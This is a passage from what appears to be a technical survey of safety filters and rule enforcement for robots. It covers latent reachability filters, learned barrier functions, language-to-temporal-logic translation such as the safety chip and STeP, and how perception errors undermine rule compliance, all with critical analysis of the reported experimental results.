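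The classical guarantee follows by the same argument as for a winning region, because every state with a value of at least zero has an action that leads to another such state. According to *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), a system that starts outside the doomed set and follows the safe policy never reaches a failure.

### Solving the equation in latent space

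Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, carry this method over to latent states. They call the result a latent safety filter and build it in four steps:

1. They train a world model on recorded trajectories, some of which include failures.
2. They label images as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(z) on the encoded images to give positive scores to the first kind and negative scores to the second.
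3. They train a value network and a fallback policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each rollout starts from a recorded frame. In one task it stops after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data.
4. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. It executes the action if V there exceeds a threshold ε, and the fallback action otherwise.

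In the third step, the networks learn a discounted form of the equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where γ is slightly below 1. The original equation can have several solutions. In the example, it also holds if the resting and held states both have a value of 0. The discounted form has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it.

However, the discount makes distant failures count for less. With γ at 0.9, the tipping bag still has a negative value, −0.8. But if the sweets slide slowly and the bag passes through several doomed states, each with a margin of 1, a state n steps before the spill has the value 1 − 2γⁿ. This value is positive when the spill is seven or more steps away, so a filter with a threshold of zero would classify those states as safe. Raising the threshold to 0.3, the value used on the real robot, extends the warning from six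 steps to nine. With γ at 0.99 and a threshold of zero, the warning is 68 steps.

The discount is one of several places where the classical argument breaks:

| Classical reachability | Latent safety filter | What the argument loses |
|---|---|---|
| Known state | Encoded images | A safe state and a doomed one may look the same |
| Exact failure set | Classifier trained on labels | A positive V rules out only failures that the classifier recognises |
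| Known dynamics | World model | A safe next state may exist only in the model |
| Exact V | Network trained on the discounted equation | A positive V no longer implies that a safe action exists, even in the model |
| Best action | Learned fallback policy | The policy may miss a safe action that does exist |

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) covers the first row, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) covers the third.

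Random outcomes weaken the argument further, because the filter averages V over the possible next states. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, the average is 0.8 and the filter permits it, even though the action makes failure unavoidable one time in ten. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several sampled outcomes as a more cautious alternative. They add that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the training data, and that their implementation has no formal assurances.

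### Trials of latent safety filters

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that must steer around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They chose 250 starting states from which the exact controller always avoids the obstacle. The latent fallback policy avoided it from 240 of them. A network trained on the same equation, but with the car's true position and dynamics, avoided it from 246. Approximating the equation therefore accounts for four of the latent policy's ten failures, and learning the car's position and dynamics from images accounts for about six.

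In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, while the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. A policy trained with a penalty for toppling knocked over a red block in 18 of 50 rollouts (36%). With the filter, this fell to 10 (20%), and the robot lifted the green block safely in all the others. If the two sets of rollouts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. A rival filter that estimates the probability of failure reduced toppling to 22%, but only with a setting that left the task unfinished 70% of the time.

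The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 trajectories of random actions and 300 demonstrations, half of which spilled sweets. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the spills by hand. They then applied the filter to a policy that had been trained on demonstrations with the opening secretly sealed and had learned from them to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A well-trained policy performed the same with and without the filter.

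Four failures in 15 are compatible with a true failure rate between 8% and 55%, so the filter clearly reduced spills but did not enforce a hard constraint. The filter also worked for bags of a different colour but failed to stop spills from stiffer M&M's bags. In the tests by Nath and colleagues, a filter of this type kept every run safe on one task and none on another.

### Adjusting an action instead of replacing it

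A filter that switches to the fallback can prevent the robot from finishing its task, as in the example where it puts the bag down. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, instead look for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

V(z′) ≥ α V(z)

apart from a small offset for learning errors. With α at 0.85 and a current value of 2, the next value must be at least 1.7, so the robot can approach the edge of the safe region only gradually. Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of condition, with 1 − α in place of α.

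This needs a value function that can rank actions, and the switching filter's value function V ranks them poorly. The filter's classifier jumps from one extreme to the other at the edge of the failure set, so V is nearly flat elsewhere and most actions look equally safe. Nakamura and colleagues add a training penalty, which needs no extra labels, to keep the slope of the margin ℓ moderate between safe and failed examples. They prove that the slope of V is at most a fixed multiple of the slope of ℓ. This shows that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth V. They take it to show that a smooth margin is necessary, which does not follow from an upper bound.

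The value network also has to be accurate for the actions that the task policy proposes. Training data from cautious behaviour alone would rarely include them, so Nakamura and colleagues take half the training rollouts from the task policy. Without this mixture, the filter spilled sweets in 20% of trials in one hardware test. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) collects the training data by running the filter itself.

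In a simulated driving task, the new filter, called LatentCBF, kept all 100 runs safe, and its average correction was 45% smaller than that of a switching filter with the same value function. Part of this difference came from the smoother value function, which made the switching filter's corrections larger. LatentCBF's average correction was 1.1, compared with 1.3 for the adjusting filter without the slope penalty.

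The clearest benefit was on the real arm, which again had to lift the bag of Skittles. The table gives the percentage of 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Adjusting, without the slope penalty | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF | 0 | 20 | 80 |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the gain from smooth correction was in finishing the task. From one of the starting positions, the policy was safe without any filter. LatentCBF had no spills in the 40 trials from the other positions, so its true spill rate from such positions is below about 7% at 95% confidence. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the learned components rule out formal guarantees.

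LatentCBF also makes little use of the world model at run time. It checks about 7,600 candidate actions in 10 milliseconds by evaluating them directly with the value network, whereas predicting the outcomes of 50 candidates with the world model exhausted the GPU memory. The world model still supplies the encoding and the rollouts for training.

### A constraint given as a photograph

The filters above have to be retrained for every new constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains one filter that accepts the constraint as an image at run time. For example, a user could photograph chocolates in one corner of a table, and the robot would avoid sweeping them there.

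Agrawal and colleagues' value function V(z; z_c) takes the current latent state z and the encoded constraint image z_c. The margin depends on how similar the two are. Raw similarity in latent space was a poor measure, so they train another network, the projector, to make similarity reflect the distance between object positions. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint.

A threshold determines how similar an image must be to count as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal prediction on pairs of images that match by the user's standard, so that a new matching pair passes with a chosen probability. They chose 90% in the robot experiments. This guarantee covers the comparison of two images, and the filter applies the same threshold to V on the assumption that the errors in V are small.

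In simulated driving with 50 different constraint images, the filter classified 8.2% of doomed states as safe, compared with 4.1% for a latent filter trained for a single obstacle. The fallback policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting states, about the same as the single-obstacle filter's 90.8%. Without the projector, the filter classified 48% of doomed states as safe.

On a real robot arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps that pushed objects towards a forbidden region. With the filter, the objects came too close in fewer than 2% of states. The method needs position labels to train the projector, and Agrawal and colleagues tested it only with constraints similar to images in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) pursues the same flexibility with language.

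Specifying a constraint with a photograph is convenient for the user, but it makes the constraint about as loose as an image goal. The photograph shows one forbidden arrangement, and the projector and the threshold determine which others are close enough to forbid.

### Choosing the vision network

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared filters built on different pretrained vision networks in three simulated tasks. They ran 50 episodes for each combination and measured the average number of unsafe states per episode. In some tasks, the simulator supplied the true distance to obstacles during training, which made the problem easier.

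In 14 of the 57 combinations of filter and task, the robot had more violations with the filter than without it. In a navigation task, for example, it entered 61 unsafe states per episode without a filter and 73 with a filter based on a frozen network called R3M.

Training the vision network further along with the filter reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. DINO-CLS, which summarises each image in a single vector, was the best choice overall. With further training, it reduced violations in the driving task from 8.18 to 0.60 without affecting success. In the navigation task, however, robots using filters trained this way reached the goal in at most 32% of episodes, while the unfiltered robot always reached it.

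Further training also changes the latent states, so a world model trained on the old ones no longer fits. Filters that used the new states had to assess each action with the value network alone. Tabbara and colleagues also found that a good failure classifier didn't ensure a good filter. A filter has to recognise states from which a spill is unavoidable, which is harder than recognising a spill. The patch features of DINOv2, which DINO-WM also uses, gave some of the best classifiers but never the fewest violations after further training.

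### What a trained certificate certifies

A barrier certificate is a function B that proves a system safe. In the version used by Anand and Kolathaya (2025), in *Safety Certification in the Latent space using Control Barrier Functions*, B is at most zero in the safe starting states and positive in the unsafe ones, and in every state some action keeps it from rising:

B(s′) ≤ B(s)

A controller that starts in a safe state and always takes such an action can never reach an unsafe one. The proof requires the inequality to hold at every state.

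Anand and Kolathaya train B and the controller as neural networks on latent states from a DINOv2 world model. The training loss adds a penalty wherever a sampled state breaks one of the conditions. If the loss fell to zero, the conditions would hold at the sampled states for the next states that the world model predicts. They could still fail between samples, and the proof would no longer apply if the controller reached a state where they failed.

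A designer could close these gaps by bounding how fast B and the model change and sampling densely enough that every state is close to a sample. Ten samples along each axis means 100 samples in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. The patch features of one image have 98,304 dimensions. Even a complete check would show only that the world model is safe.

Anand and Kolathaya aimed for a "provably correct" certificate but conclude that their method provides no formal guarantees. They tested it on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car but did not report how many trials succeeded. The pendulum controller started in the unsafe region and reached the safe one, which is useful, but a certificate is meant to guarantee that runs that start safe stay safe. Until someone verifies the inequality, the trained function is in effect another safety score like V.

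### From "always avoid" to "not before check-in"

Nearly all these systems enforce only rules of the form "always avoid". The safety Bellman equation has this form built in, because it tracks the smallest margin over time. He and colleagues write their rules in a fragment of temporal logic that allows "until" and "eventually", but both rules they test require the agent to stay out of unsafe states until the episode ends. Nakamura and colleagues note that earlier work with temporal logic could express richer rules, but only with hand-designed predicates.

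The running example's φ closes the centre cell until the cube has visited the check-in cell. A filter trained on images of the cube in the centre would enforce "always not c", which satisfies φ but keeps the centre closed even after a check-in. Relabelling the images doesn't help, because they don't show whether the cube has checked in. A world model with a memory, such as Dreamer's, might retain the check-in, but nothing ensures that it does.

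The designer can instead add the automaton's state q to the latent state, as the shields for finite models do:

V(z, q) = min{ ℓ(z, q), max over a of V(z′, q′) }

Here q′ is the automaton's state after it reads z′. While q is locked, ℓ is the score of the classifier for the centre cell. Once q is open, ℓ is a fixed positive number, say 1, and in the violated state it is −1. If the classifier's scores are also 1 and −1, the two filters treat a push from cell 1 into the centre as follows:

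| Check-in | Filter for "always not c" | Filter for φ |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet | V = −1, blocked | V = −1, blocked |
| Done | V = −1, blocked | V = 1, permitted |

This requires a second classifier, for the check-in cell, but the automaton itself isn't learned. A recorded frame doesn't show the automaton's state, so the training rollouts should start from each frame twice, once with the automaton locked and once with it open. At run time, the filter can use the predicted q′ to check a proposed action, but it should update the stored q only from the real image that follows. Otherwise, a predicted check-in that never took place would open the centre. The value network also has to learn more values for each latent state as the automaton grows. The medic rule tested by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues would require 22.

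The alternative is to train a separate filter for each state of the automaton and switch between them. This is easy for φ because the designer can run the filter for "always not c" and turn it off at check-in. With AnySafe, the designer could do the same by supplying a photograph of the cube in the centre and removing the photograph after check-in.

Switching is riskier when a rule becomes stricter partway through. Suppose a car may cross a line until a traffic light turns red. If the light changes when the car is 6 m from the line, travelling at 10 m/s and needing 10 m to stop, the newly activated filter starts in a doomed state. A filter trained on z and q together could slow the car beforehand, provided the world model includes the possibility that the light changes and the filter plans for the worst outcome instead of the average.

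## Experiments in which the goal is a sentence and the constraint a formula

In the running example, a designer writes φ and builds its automaton. A user who can't write formulas could state the same rule in a sentence, such as "don't enter the centre before checking in", and have a language model translate it into a formula. The task can stay in ordinary language for a learned model to interpret, while a program checks the translated rule.

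### The safety chip

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, set out an early version of this design. Their agent is a language model that carries out household instructions in steps such as "walk to bathroom" or "grab book". The safety chip is a separate module that works in four stages:

1. A person writes each rule in English, and a language model translates it into linear temporal logic. The model picks out the phrases that name things, matches them to a fixed list of objects, replaces them with letters, translates the simplified sentence and puts the objects back.
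2. An expert in temporal logic checks the formulas.
3. A program joins the formulas with "and" and turns them into one automaton. It blocks any step after which the automaton could no longer reach an accepting state, meaning a state in which the rules are satisfied.
4. After a block, a language model explains which rule the step would break, and the chip adds the explanation to the agent's prompt.

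The fourth stage makes the agent less likely to propose the same forbidden step again. Because household tasks end, the chip can also enforce some rules that require something to happen eventually. For example, if the rule is "close the fridge if you have opened it", the chip blocks the agent's final step, "done", while the fridge is open.

Yang and colleagues tested the chip in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules at a time. One set of rules covered only room visits, such as their order or how many were allowed, and the other also covered objects. The table shows the percentage of runs that completed the task and the percentage that broke no rules.

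| Agent | Room rules: completed | Room rules: no violation | Household rules: completed | Household rules: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given the rules | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Safety chip, formulas checked | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

When experts reworded the rules in the prompt more precisely, the share of runs without a violation hardly changed (54% and 62%). All these agents used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the prompting results are a poor guide to current models.

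The 100% figures are less impressive than they look because the simulator supplied the truth value of every predicate and the program blocked every step that would break a checked formula, so violations were almost impossible. The agent still completed 98% of its tasks, which is the more informative result.

Yang and colleagues then gave Spot, a four-legged robot, two tasks with up to ten rules. With the chip, the robot broke no rules and succeeded in 98% of runs. With the rules in the prompt, it succeeded equally often but kept all the rules in only 34% of runs. For this test, they assumed that the checked formulas were translated correctly and that the robot had no mechanical failures.

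The chip is guaranteed to detect every violation in advance, assuming "perfect truth value functions and transition model", meaning that the system reads each predicate correctly and knows what each step will change. Even then, the chip checks only whether the automaton has a path to an accepting state, not whether the robot can follow that path in the world. The automaton always has a transition from "fridge open" to "fridge closed", so the chip would let the robot open a fridge whose door jams open. The safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues avoids this mistake because it includes what the environment can do.

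### Errors in the translation

The guarantee also depends on whether the formula translates the sentence correctly. The safety chip paper contains two kinds of translation error that would matter in the running example. One of its figures translates "don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with strong until, while an appendix uses weak until for the same sentence pattern. A worked example in the translator's prompt also reverses the terms, pairing "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A until the robot is at B.

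Applied to the rule about the centre cell, these errors give the following results:

| Route of the cube | Intended: ¬c W k | Strong until: ¬c U k | Reversed: ¬k W c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 8 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| 0, 3, 6, 7, 8 | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| 0, 4, 8 | violated | violated | satisfied |

Under strong until, the cube must also check in. The automaton for this formula has the same three states and the same transitions as the one for φ, but "locked" is no longer an acceptable final state. The chip would therefore block the same pushes under both formulas, so using strong until by mistake would leave the centre protected. The difference would appear only when the agent tried to stop. If the cube had reached cell 8 through cells 3, 6 and 7, the arm would have to push it through cell 5 to cell 2 and back, which takes four extra pushes. If something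 blocked cell 2, the agent could never finish.

The reversed formula is dangerous because it blocks the check-in and lets the cube go straight through the centre. A monitor would enforce it perfectly, and a count of violations measured against the formula would be zero.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, human review raised the share of runs without a violation from 84% to 100% for the room rules and from 94% to 100% for the household rules. It also raised task success by 22 and 10 percentage points, respectively, because wrong formulas had been blocking harmless steps. But the reviewers were experts checking short, separate rules. The evaluation also measured safety by the automaton's states, so it might not reveal an error the reviewers missed.

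Users who can't read formulas could check a back-translation, in which a model turns the formula into English without seeing the original sentence. Neither the safety chip paper nor the later work on STeP measures how many errors this catches. A back-translation should expose the reversed formula, which would read "don't check in until the cube has been in the centre". It could easily miss the strong until, because "stay out of the centre until the cube has checked in" is a natural translation of the formula with either operator. Showing the user a few example routes, like those in the table, would distinguish all three formulas.

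The chip's explanations can't replace back-translation, because the model that writes them receives the original English rules along with the blocked step and may produce a plausible reason for a block that the English rule doesn't justify. A designer can also sample several translations and keep the most common one, but this doesn't help with an error the model makes consistently, such as one copied from its prompt.

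### STeP: from an instruction to robot motion

The safety chip approves or blocks whole steps and leaves the motion to the robot's existing skills. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, use the formula to control the motion as well. A vision-language model, GPT-5.4, reads the instruction and an image of the scene and writes one formula in signal temporal logic. It has to build the formula from a fixed library of predicates, such as "grasped" and "placed". The formula has the form

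(always χ₁) and … and (always χ_p) and goal₁ and … and goal_n

where each χ is a restriction, such as staying away from an obstacle, and each goal has a time window. A program splits the formula into subtasks, for instance opening a drawer, picking up an object and placing it inside. Each subtask keeps all the restrictions, so the robot doesn't drop a rule when it moves on to the next stage. The task is therefore loose only until the model has translated it, and a misread goal becomes as exact as a misread rule.

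For each subtask, a conventional planner finds a collision-free path, and a fast controller follows it. Ten times a second, the controller searches for the next 16 actions, a horizon of 1.6 seconds, that minimise

distance from the path + effort − λρ

where ρ is the robustness score of the subtask's formula. It executes the first action and searches again.

The controller predicts the consequences of an action with a hand-written equation, in which the next joint positions are the current ones plus a fixed multiple of the action. It assumes that a grasped object moves with the gripper and that other objects and people stay where they were last observed for all 16 steps. This avoids the errors of a learned world model but only works for motions that such a simple equation describes.

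Because ρ is one term in a sum, the controller treats the restrictions as a penalty. ρ can also fail to reflect a violation, because the formula joins the goal and the restrictions with "and", which takes the smallest of their scores. Suppose the gripper will still be 0.3 m from its target after 1.6 seconds, which gives the goal a score of −0.3. A path that cuts 0.01 m into a forbidden region scores −0.01 on that restriction, while a path that stays 0.05 m outside scores 0.05. In both cases ρ is −0.3, so it does not favor the safe path.

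The controller uses a smooth approximation of the smallest score. Unlike the one used by Zhao and colleagues, it errs in the unsafe direction, by overestimating that score. If the gaps to a forbidden region are 0.07, 0.05, −0.01, 0.06 and 0.07 m, the exact score for "always stay outside" is −0.01, a violation. With the paper's settings, the approximation gives about 0.012, which would count as satisfied.

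STeP also has a monitor that computes the robustness score during execution and prompts the vision-language model for a new plan if a restriction's score falls too low or a goal misses its time window. In one test, a ketchup bottle kept a drawer from closing. With a record of the scores, which showed the drawer stuck at one position, the system solved the problem in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 without the record. However, replanning can't undo a safety violation that has already happened.

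### STeP against a hand-built cost

Torshizi and colleagues built LIBERO-Constrained from a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. It contains 49 combinations of a task and a constraint, such as a forbidden region, a required order or a deadline. In the main baseline, the same vision-language model writes the requirements as a cost function for the controller, without a formula. The table also includes SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into robot actions. All figures are percentages, and "safe success" means completing the task without a violation.

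| System | Task success | Violations | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| STeP | 88 | 20 | 80 |
| Requirements written as a cost | 27 | 55 | 20 |
| SmolVLA | 35 | 53 | 14 |

The 60-point gap in safe success does not isolate the formula's effect on safety, because the baseline failed to complete most tasks even when violations are ignored, and both systems encode their requirements in a cost function. Much of STeP's advantage probably comes from splitting the task into stages and monitoring each one. Its figures match a single attempt at each combination, with 39 safe successes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 66% and 90%.

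STeP broke no rules in the 8 combinations that concerned order or preconditions. It did worse with spatial constraints (74% safe success) and with timing (73%). A deadline 20 seconds away has little influence on the controller for the first 18.4 seconds, because until then the deadline lies beyond the horizon. The controller can wait if it is early, but if it is behind, the deadline may come within the horizon too late for it to catch up.

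In the simulator, STeP read the objects' positions from the program's internal state. On a real UR3e robot arm, it located them with a camera, so it could misread predicates. The four types of task involved avoiding a region, sorting objects, sharing a workspace and handling fragile items. STeP had a higher safe success rate than the cost baseline in all four, and the largest gain was 45 percentage points, on fragile items.

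On standard LIBERO tasks, STeP succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 97% for π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model. But when the test moved the objects or changed the target, STeP succeeded 54–89% of the time in five of six settings, while π0.5 never exceeded 38%.

### Feeding the formula to the policy

Training can also make a policy respond to formulas. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encode the formula as a graph of its operators and give it to π0.5 along with the images and the instruction. They first train the policy to imitate flights that satisfy the given formula, then to prefer such flights over matched ones that violate it.

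The Logic-VLA experiments used a simulated quadcopter and formulas about its position over time. On formulas from the training set, Logic-VLA satisfied the formula in 82.0% of flights, compared with 41.3% for the policy without the extra input. Satisfaction rose from 50.0% to 74.8% on formulas with new thresholds and time windows, and from 56.8% to 82.0% on formulas with new structures. Success on the instructed task fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. Directly rewarding the robustness score during training was less effective, since the stronger of two settings raised satisfaction on the training formulas to 78.8% but cut task success to 45.0%.

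These are useful gains from a single policy that handles many rules, but between 18% and 25% of flights still violated the formula. The formula only changes which actions the policy is likely to choose, and no component checks the chosen action. Even a much lower average violation rate over test flights would therefore not guarantee that the next flight satisfies the formula.

Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, intervene while the policy is choosing its actions. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and turns them into an action sequence over many small denoising steps. At each step, the method predicts the resulting states with a learned world model, computes their robustness score ρ, and changes the actions a to raise it:

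a ← denoised a + λ∇ρ + noise

Here ∇ρ is the direction in which changing the actions increases the score fastest. After the last denoising step, the method adjusts the actions a few more times in this direction.

In the only task tested, a simulated arm had to drop a can into a box without tilting the can by more than 5°. Over 50 runs, guidance reduced the violation rate from 84% to 4%, and every run completed the task. Choosing the best of several unguided samples by the same predicted score gave a violation rate of 82%, probably because the policy rarely proposed a motion that kept the can upright. If so, a constrained planner that only discarded samples would often have nothing left to execute.

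But guidance doesn't make the constraint hard either. If the score is still negative after the last adjustment, the robot executes the actions anyway. The two violations in 50 runs are compatible with a true violation rate between about 0.5% and 14%. A designer could add a final check that rejects any sequence with a negative score and switches to a backup policy. That would enforce the rule only in the world model's predictions, and the adjustments may have exploited the model's errors, as in the planning studies described earlier.

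Two other methods enforce the constraint when the model chooses an action, without retraining the model. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) describes a way to restrict a pretrained model's actions at run time so that they provably satisfy a signal temporal logic formula. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) make the smallest change to the model's action distribution that meets a hard feasibility condition at each step.

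### Safe now, stuck later

Enforcing φ at each step has to account for what the arm can still do afterwards. Suppose the arm can push the cube only right or down, and the instruction is to put it in cell 5. Pushing the cube down from cell 0 to cell 3 is safe, and it could stay there forever without breaking φ, but it can no longer reach cell 5 without doing so. If the arm pushes it right, it enters the centre before the check-in, and the route through cells 6, 7 and 8 ends below cell 5. The arm should have pushed the cube right from the start, through cells 1 and 2, and then down.

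If the translator had written ¬c U k, the push down would also make the formula itself impossible to satisfy, because the cube could no longer reach the check-in cell. The safety chip would still permit the push, because the automaton has a transition from "locked" to "open".

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call such an action a safe dead end. It passes the check on the next step but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. Another controller might still manage it. Bastani's recoverability check doesn't detect this kind of dead end, because it asks only whether the system can stay safe. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with four actions:

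| Action | Policy's probability | Next step safe? | Chance of safe completion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Safe dead end | 8/27 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain route | 2/27 | yes | 1/4 | 1/54 |
| Reliable route | 1/27 | yes | 1 | 1/27 |

The policy alone gives the shortcut the highest probability. A filter that checks only the next step removes the shortcut but leaves the dead end with 8/11 of the remaining probability. Multiplying the policy's probability by the chance of safe completion removes both the shortcut and the dead end, and makes the reliable route twice as likely as the uncertain one.

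Computing that chance exactly requires considering every possible future, so the practical method, VICS-G, instead uses a hand-set score that penalises repeated and recently failed actions. It compares alternatives only after a warning sign, such as an attempt to repeat a failed move, so it does not examine dead ends that trigger no warning.

In tests on three simulated household tasks, with two versions of a policy for each, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% compared with the unmodified policy, and task success never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. A filter based only on immediate risk, adapted from the constrained decoding work, reduced costs further but lowered task success by 3.5 to 20.3 points. In a search task, for example, the unmodified policy had an average cost of 7.97 and succeeded 78% of the time. With the immediate filter, the average cost was 0.93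 and the success rate 67.5%. With VICS-G, they were 3.39 and 75.5%.

VICS-G does not enforce a hard constraint. In the worst setting, the robot averaged 7.8 violations per episode. It is also unclear how much the score for future prospects contributed, because when Nguyen and colleagues compared VICS-G with and without it, the differences in cost and violations were within the range of chance in all six settings.

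Another experiment used real lookahead, with a simulator playing out four futures for each of up to three actions at one early decision. Safe completions rose from 48 to 52 out of 172, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four futures are also too few to identify a dead end reliably. An action with a one-in-four chance of safe completion would fail in all four about 32% of the time and look the same as one with no chance.

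## Measurements of whether the constraint's predicates are true of the world

A planner can enforce a formula correctly and still let the robot break the rule, because it checks the formula against the truth values that the system assigns to the predicates, and those values can be wrong. In many of the experiments described so far, a simulator supplied the values. A robot that works from camera images has to infer them, and each wrong value is a grounding error. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives an example from a book-sorting task. An object near the gripper can look as if the robot is holding it, so a system that must label each predicate either true or false may conclude that the robot already has the book.

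In the robot experiments of *SkillWrapper* (2025), a vision-language model usually classified predicates correctly, but the planner that relied on its classifications did much worse, partly because a single misclassified predicate can make planning fail.

### A forbidden cell and a learned position

Waldner and colleagues measured grounding error in the pushing task that the running example comes from. The goal is always the cell opposite the cube's starting cell, which gives eight tasks. Each agent ran 400 episodes, 50 per task.

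The planner, which uses DINO-WM as its world model, builds a tree of plans up to three pushes long and discards any push predicted to put the cube in a forbidden cell. A probe reads the cube's position from the predicted latent state and from the encoded goal, and the planner selects the plan whose predicted position is closest to the goal position.

Waldner and colleagues wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic rather than temporal logic, so the rules can express what an agent must or may do, which rule prevails when two conflict, and what the agent must do after breaking one. The rules forbid entering the centre cell. When a sign is yellow, the arm must take the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green, and a permission to enter overrides the ban. Otherwise the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

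The logic has no "until" operator, so the sign serves the same purpose as the automaton does for φ. The lesson also applies to temporal logic because both kinds of rule depend on the same predicate, "the cube is in the centre cell". If the probe misreads the cube's predicted position, the planner keeps a push it should discard or discards one it should keep, whichever language the rule is written in.

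The experiment leaves out false check-ins, the most dangerous error in the running example. The simulator changes the sign according to the cube's true position, so a misplaced cube can't trigger one. A system that inferred check-ins from images might do worse than the results below.

### The cost of learned perception

An agent complied with the rules in an episode if no part of the cube entered the centre illegally. The constrained agent complied in 64.7% of episodes, 5.9 times as often as an agent without rules. An oracle agent with the same rules and planner, but with true positions from the simulator, complied in 93%. The oracle used neither the world model nor the probe, so the gap of 28.3 percentage points combines the errors of both.

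Waldner and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual positions of the cube for every executed push, pooling the runs of three agents:

| | Error | Share of a cell's width (0.133 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.019 m | 14% |
| Mean | 0.031 m | 23% |
| 90th percentile | 0.067 m | 50% |
| 99th percentile | 0.190 m | 143% |

When the 0.09 m cube sits in the middle of cell 1, its side is only 0.0215 m from the centre cell. An error of median size towards the centre is nearly as large as this gap, and one of mean size is larger.

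Adding a safety margin of 0.04 m around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%, which recovers most of the difference from the oracle. But if the margin applies to every side of the cube, anything above 0.043 m leaves no place on the grid where a whole cube fits outside the enlarged zone. A margin that covered the 99th-percentile error would have to be wider than a cell. Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction for these large errors, but a bound that covered them everywhere would forbid every position, so the bound would have to be wide only where the model is unreliable.

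The rules also reduced task success, from 99.8% without them to 66.2%. Much of this loss came from violations rather than caution. When a cube has crossed the centre illegally, the sign turns red at check-in and the arm has to stop, so a grounding error can make the agent both break a rule and miss the goal. This is also why task success rose along with compliance when the agent used a margin.

### Repairs for violations that never happened

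One rule, a repair duty, requires the arm to move the cube to the nearest legal cell if the cube is in the centre illegally. This duty took effect 129 times for the constrained agent. The cube was in the centre in 61 of these cases, but in the other 68 (53%) the system had misread its position. The arm then had to change its goal to correct a violation that had not occurred, and the compliance rate does not account for these unnecessary changes.

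The probe need not be very inaccurate to produce a false-alarm rate this high. The ban was in force for 841 decisions, and the cube was outside the centre for 766 of them. If all 68 false alarms fell among those 766, the system misplaced the cube in about 9% of them. But the cube was in the centre for only 75 decisions, so even this error rate produces almost as many false alarms as real intrusions.

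Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show that the problem remains even with a much better detector. Their robot moves around an office grid of 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. Its sensor detects a coffee machine 99% of the time when there is one and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there isn't. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, a positive reading is correct only 65% of the time. Their method therefore tracks a probability for each state of the task's automaton instead of committing to one.

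The repair duty is still useful, because a rule can change while the robot is acting. In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues forced the sign back to white at step 3 and added a rule that sent the cube back to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 episodes, and in 112 of these it had been there with permission. In 114 of those 152 episodes, the arm moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step. An automaton for "always not c" cannot guide this repair, because it never leaves its violated state.

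### One ban, four readings

Even an agent that knows the cube's exact position needs a definition of "in the centre cell". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates codification, which turns a sentence into a formula, from concretization, which gives the formula's predicates a physical meaning. The reversed "until" in the safety chip's prompt was an error of codification. Waldner and colleagues measured how much concretization matters by scoring the same episodes under four readings of the ban. The table shows the percentage of episodes that complied:

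| Agent | Cube's centre, at rest | Whole cube, at rest | Cube's centre, full path | Whole cube, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 97.8 | 83.3 | 94.8 | 65.5 |
| Penalty for violations | 68.0 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 44.8 |
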